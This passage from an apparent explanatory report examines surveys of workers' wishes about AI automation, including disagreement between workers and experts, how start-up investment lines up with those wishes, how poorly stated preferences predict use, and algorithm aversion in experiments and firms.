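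Workers also answered a more direct question about how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do it completely. The most common reason for wanting this was to free up time for more valuable work. In spoken answers, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust of its accuracy or reliability and 23% mentioned losing their job. Only about 6% of all participants therefore mentioned a fear of being replaced, though others may have kept quiet about it.

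Workers and experts chose the same level on the Human Agency Scale for 26.9% of tasks. Workers thought more human involvement was needed than experts did for 47.5% of tasks, and experts thought more was needed for the remaining quarter or so. The experts rated 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, as mainly H1, which made them the jobs that AI seemed closest to taking over. Five of the ten occupations with the largest disagreements between workers and experts were among these 16.

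The experts' ratings are imprecise. Their agreement with each other on the scale, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers often require at least 0.67. The ratings also describe the AI of early 2025. Agents have improved so much since then that experts would probably now give many tasks a lower level.

To compare workers' wishes with investment, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks their products might serve. They report that 41.0% of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate, and call this a critical mismatch. But those tasks made up about 44% of all the tasks in the survey. The matches were therefore roughly proportional to the number of wanted and unwanted tasks, so workers' wishes may have made little difference.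 The comparison counts companies instead of money, so a few very large investments could change the result.

### How well stated preferences predict use

The same survey allows a rough test of whether people use AI where they say they want it. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's Claude chat application in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues conclude that usage data may lag behind what workers need. The figure could equally mean that what people say they want doesn't predict well what they do. Some of these occupations may also employ few people, and a chat application could not yet do many of their tasks, so the figure can't show which explanation is right.

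Workers also disagree widely about how much they want a given task automated. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people wanted automation. The share rose to about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had selected those tasks partly because workers agreed about them. A company that automates a task because the average worker wants it automated may still be acting against the wishes of many others.

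People's choices are better evidence than their stated wishes when the choices have consequences. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose a forecasting method knowing that it would affect their pay, and many still chose the less accurate one. They also cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms to make forecasts, and those that did made smaller errors. Better-run firms might both use algorithms and forecast well for other reasons, so the survey doesn't show how much accuracy the other firms lost by not using algorithms.

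Managers usually decide whether a company buys a system, so employees' preferences have more influence on how it is used afterwards. Staff who dislike a system can ignore its advice, as two of the three radiology departments did, or work around it, like the plant operators Bainbridge described who switched their process back to manual at night. Staff who like it too much may stop checking it. In each case, the company's records would still show the system as adopted.
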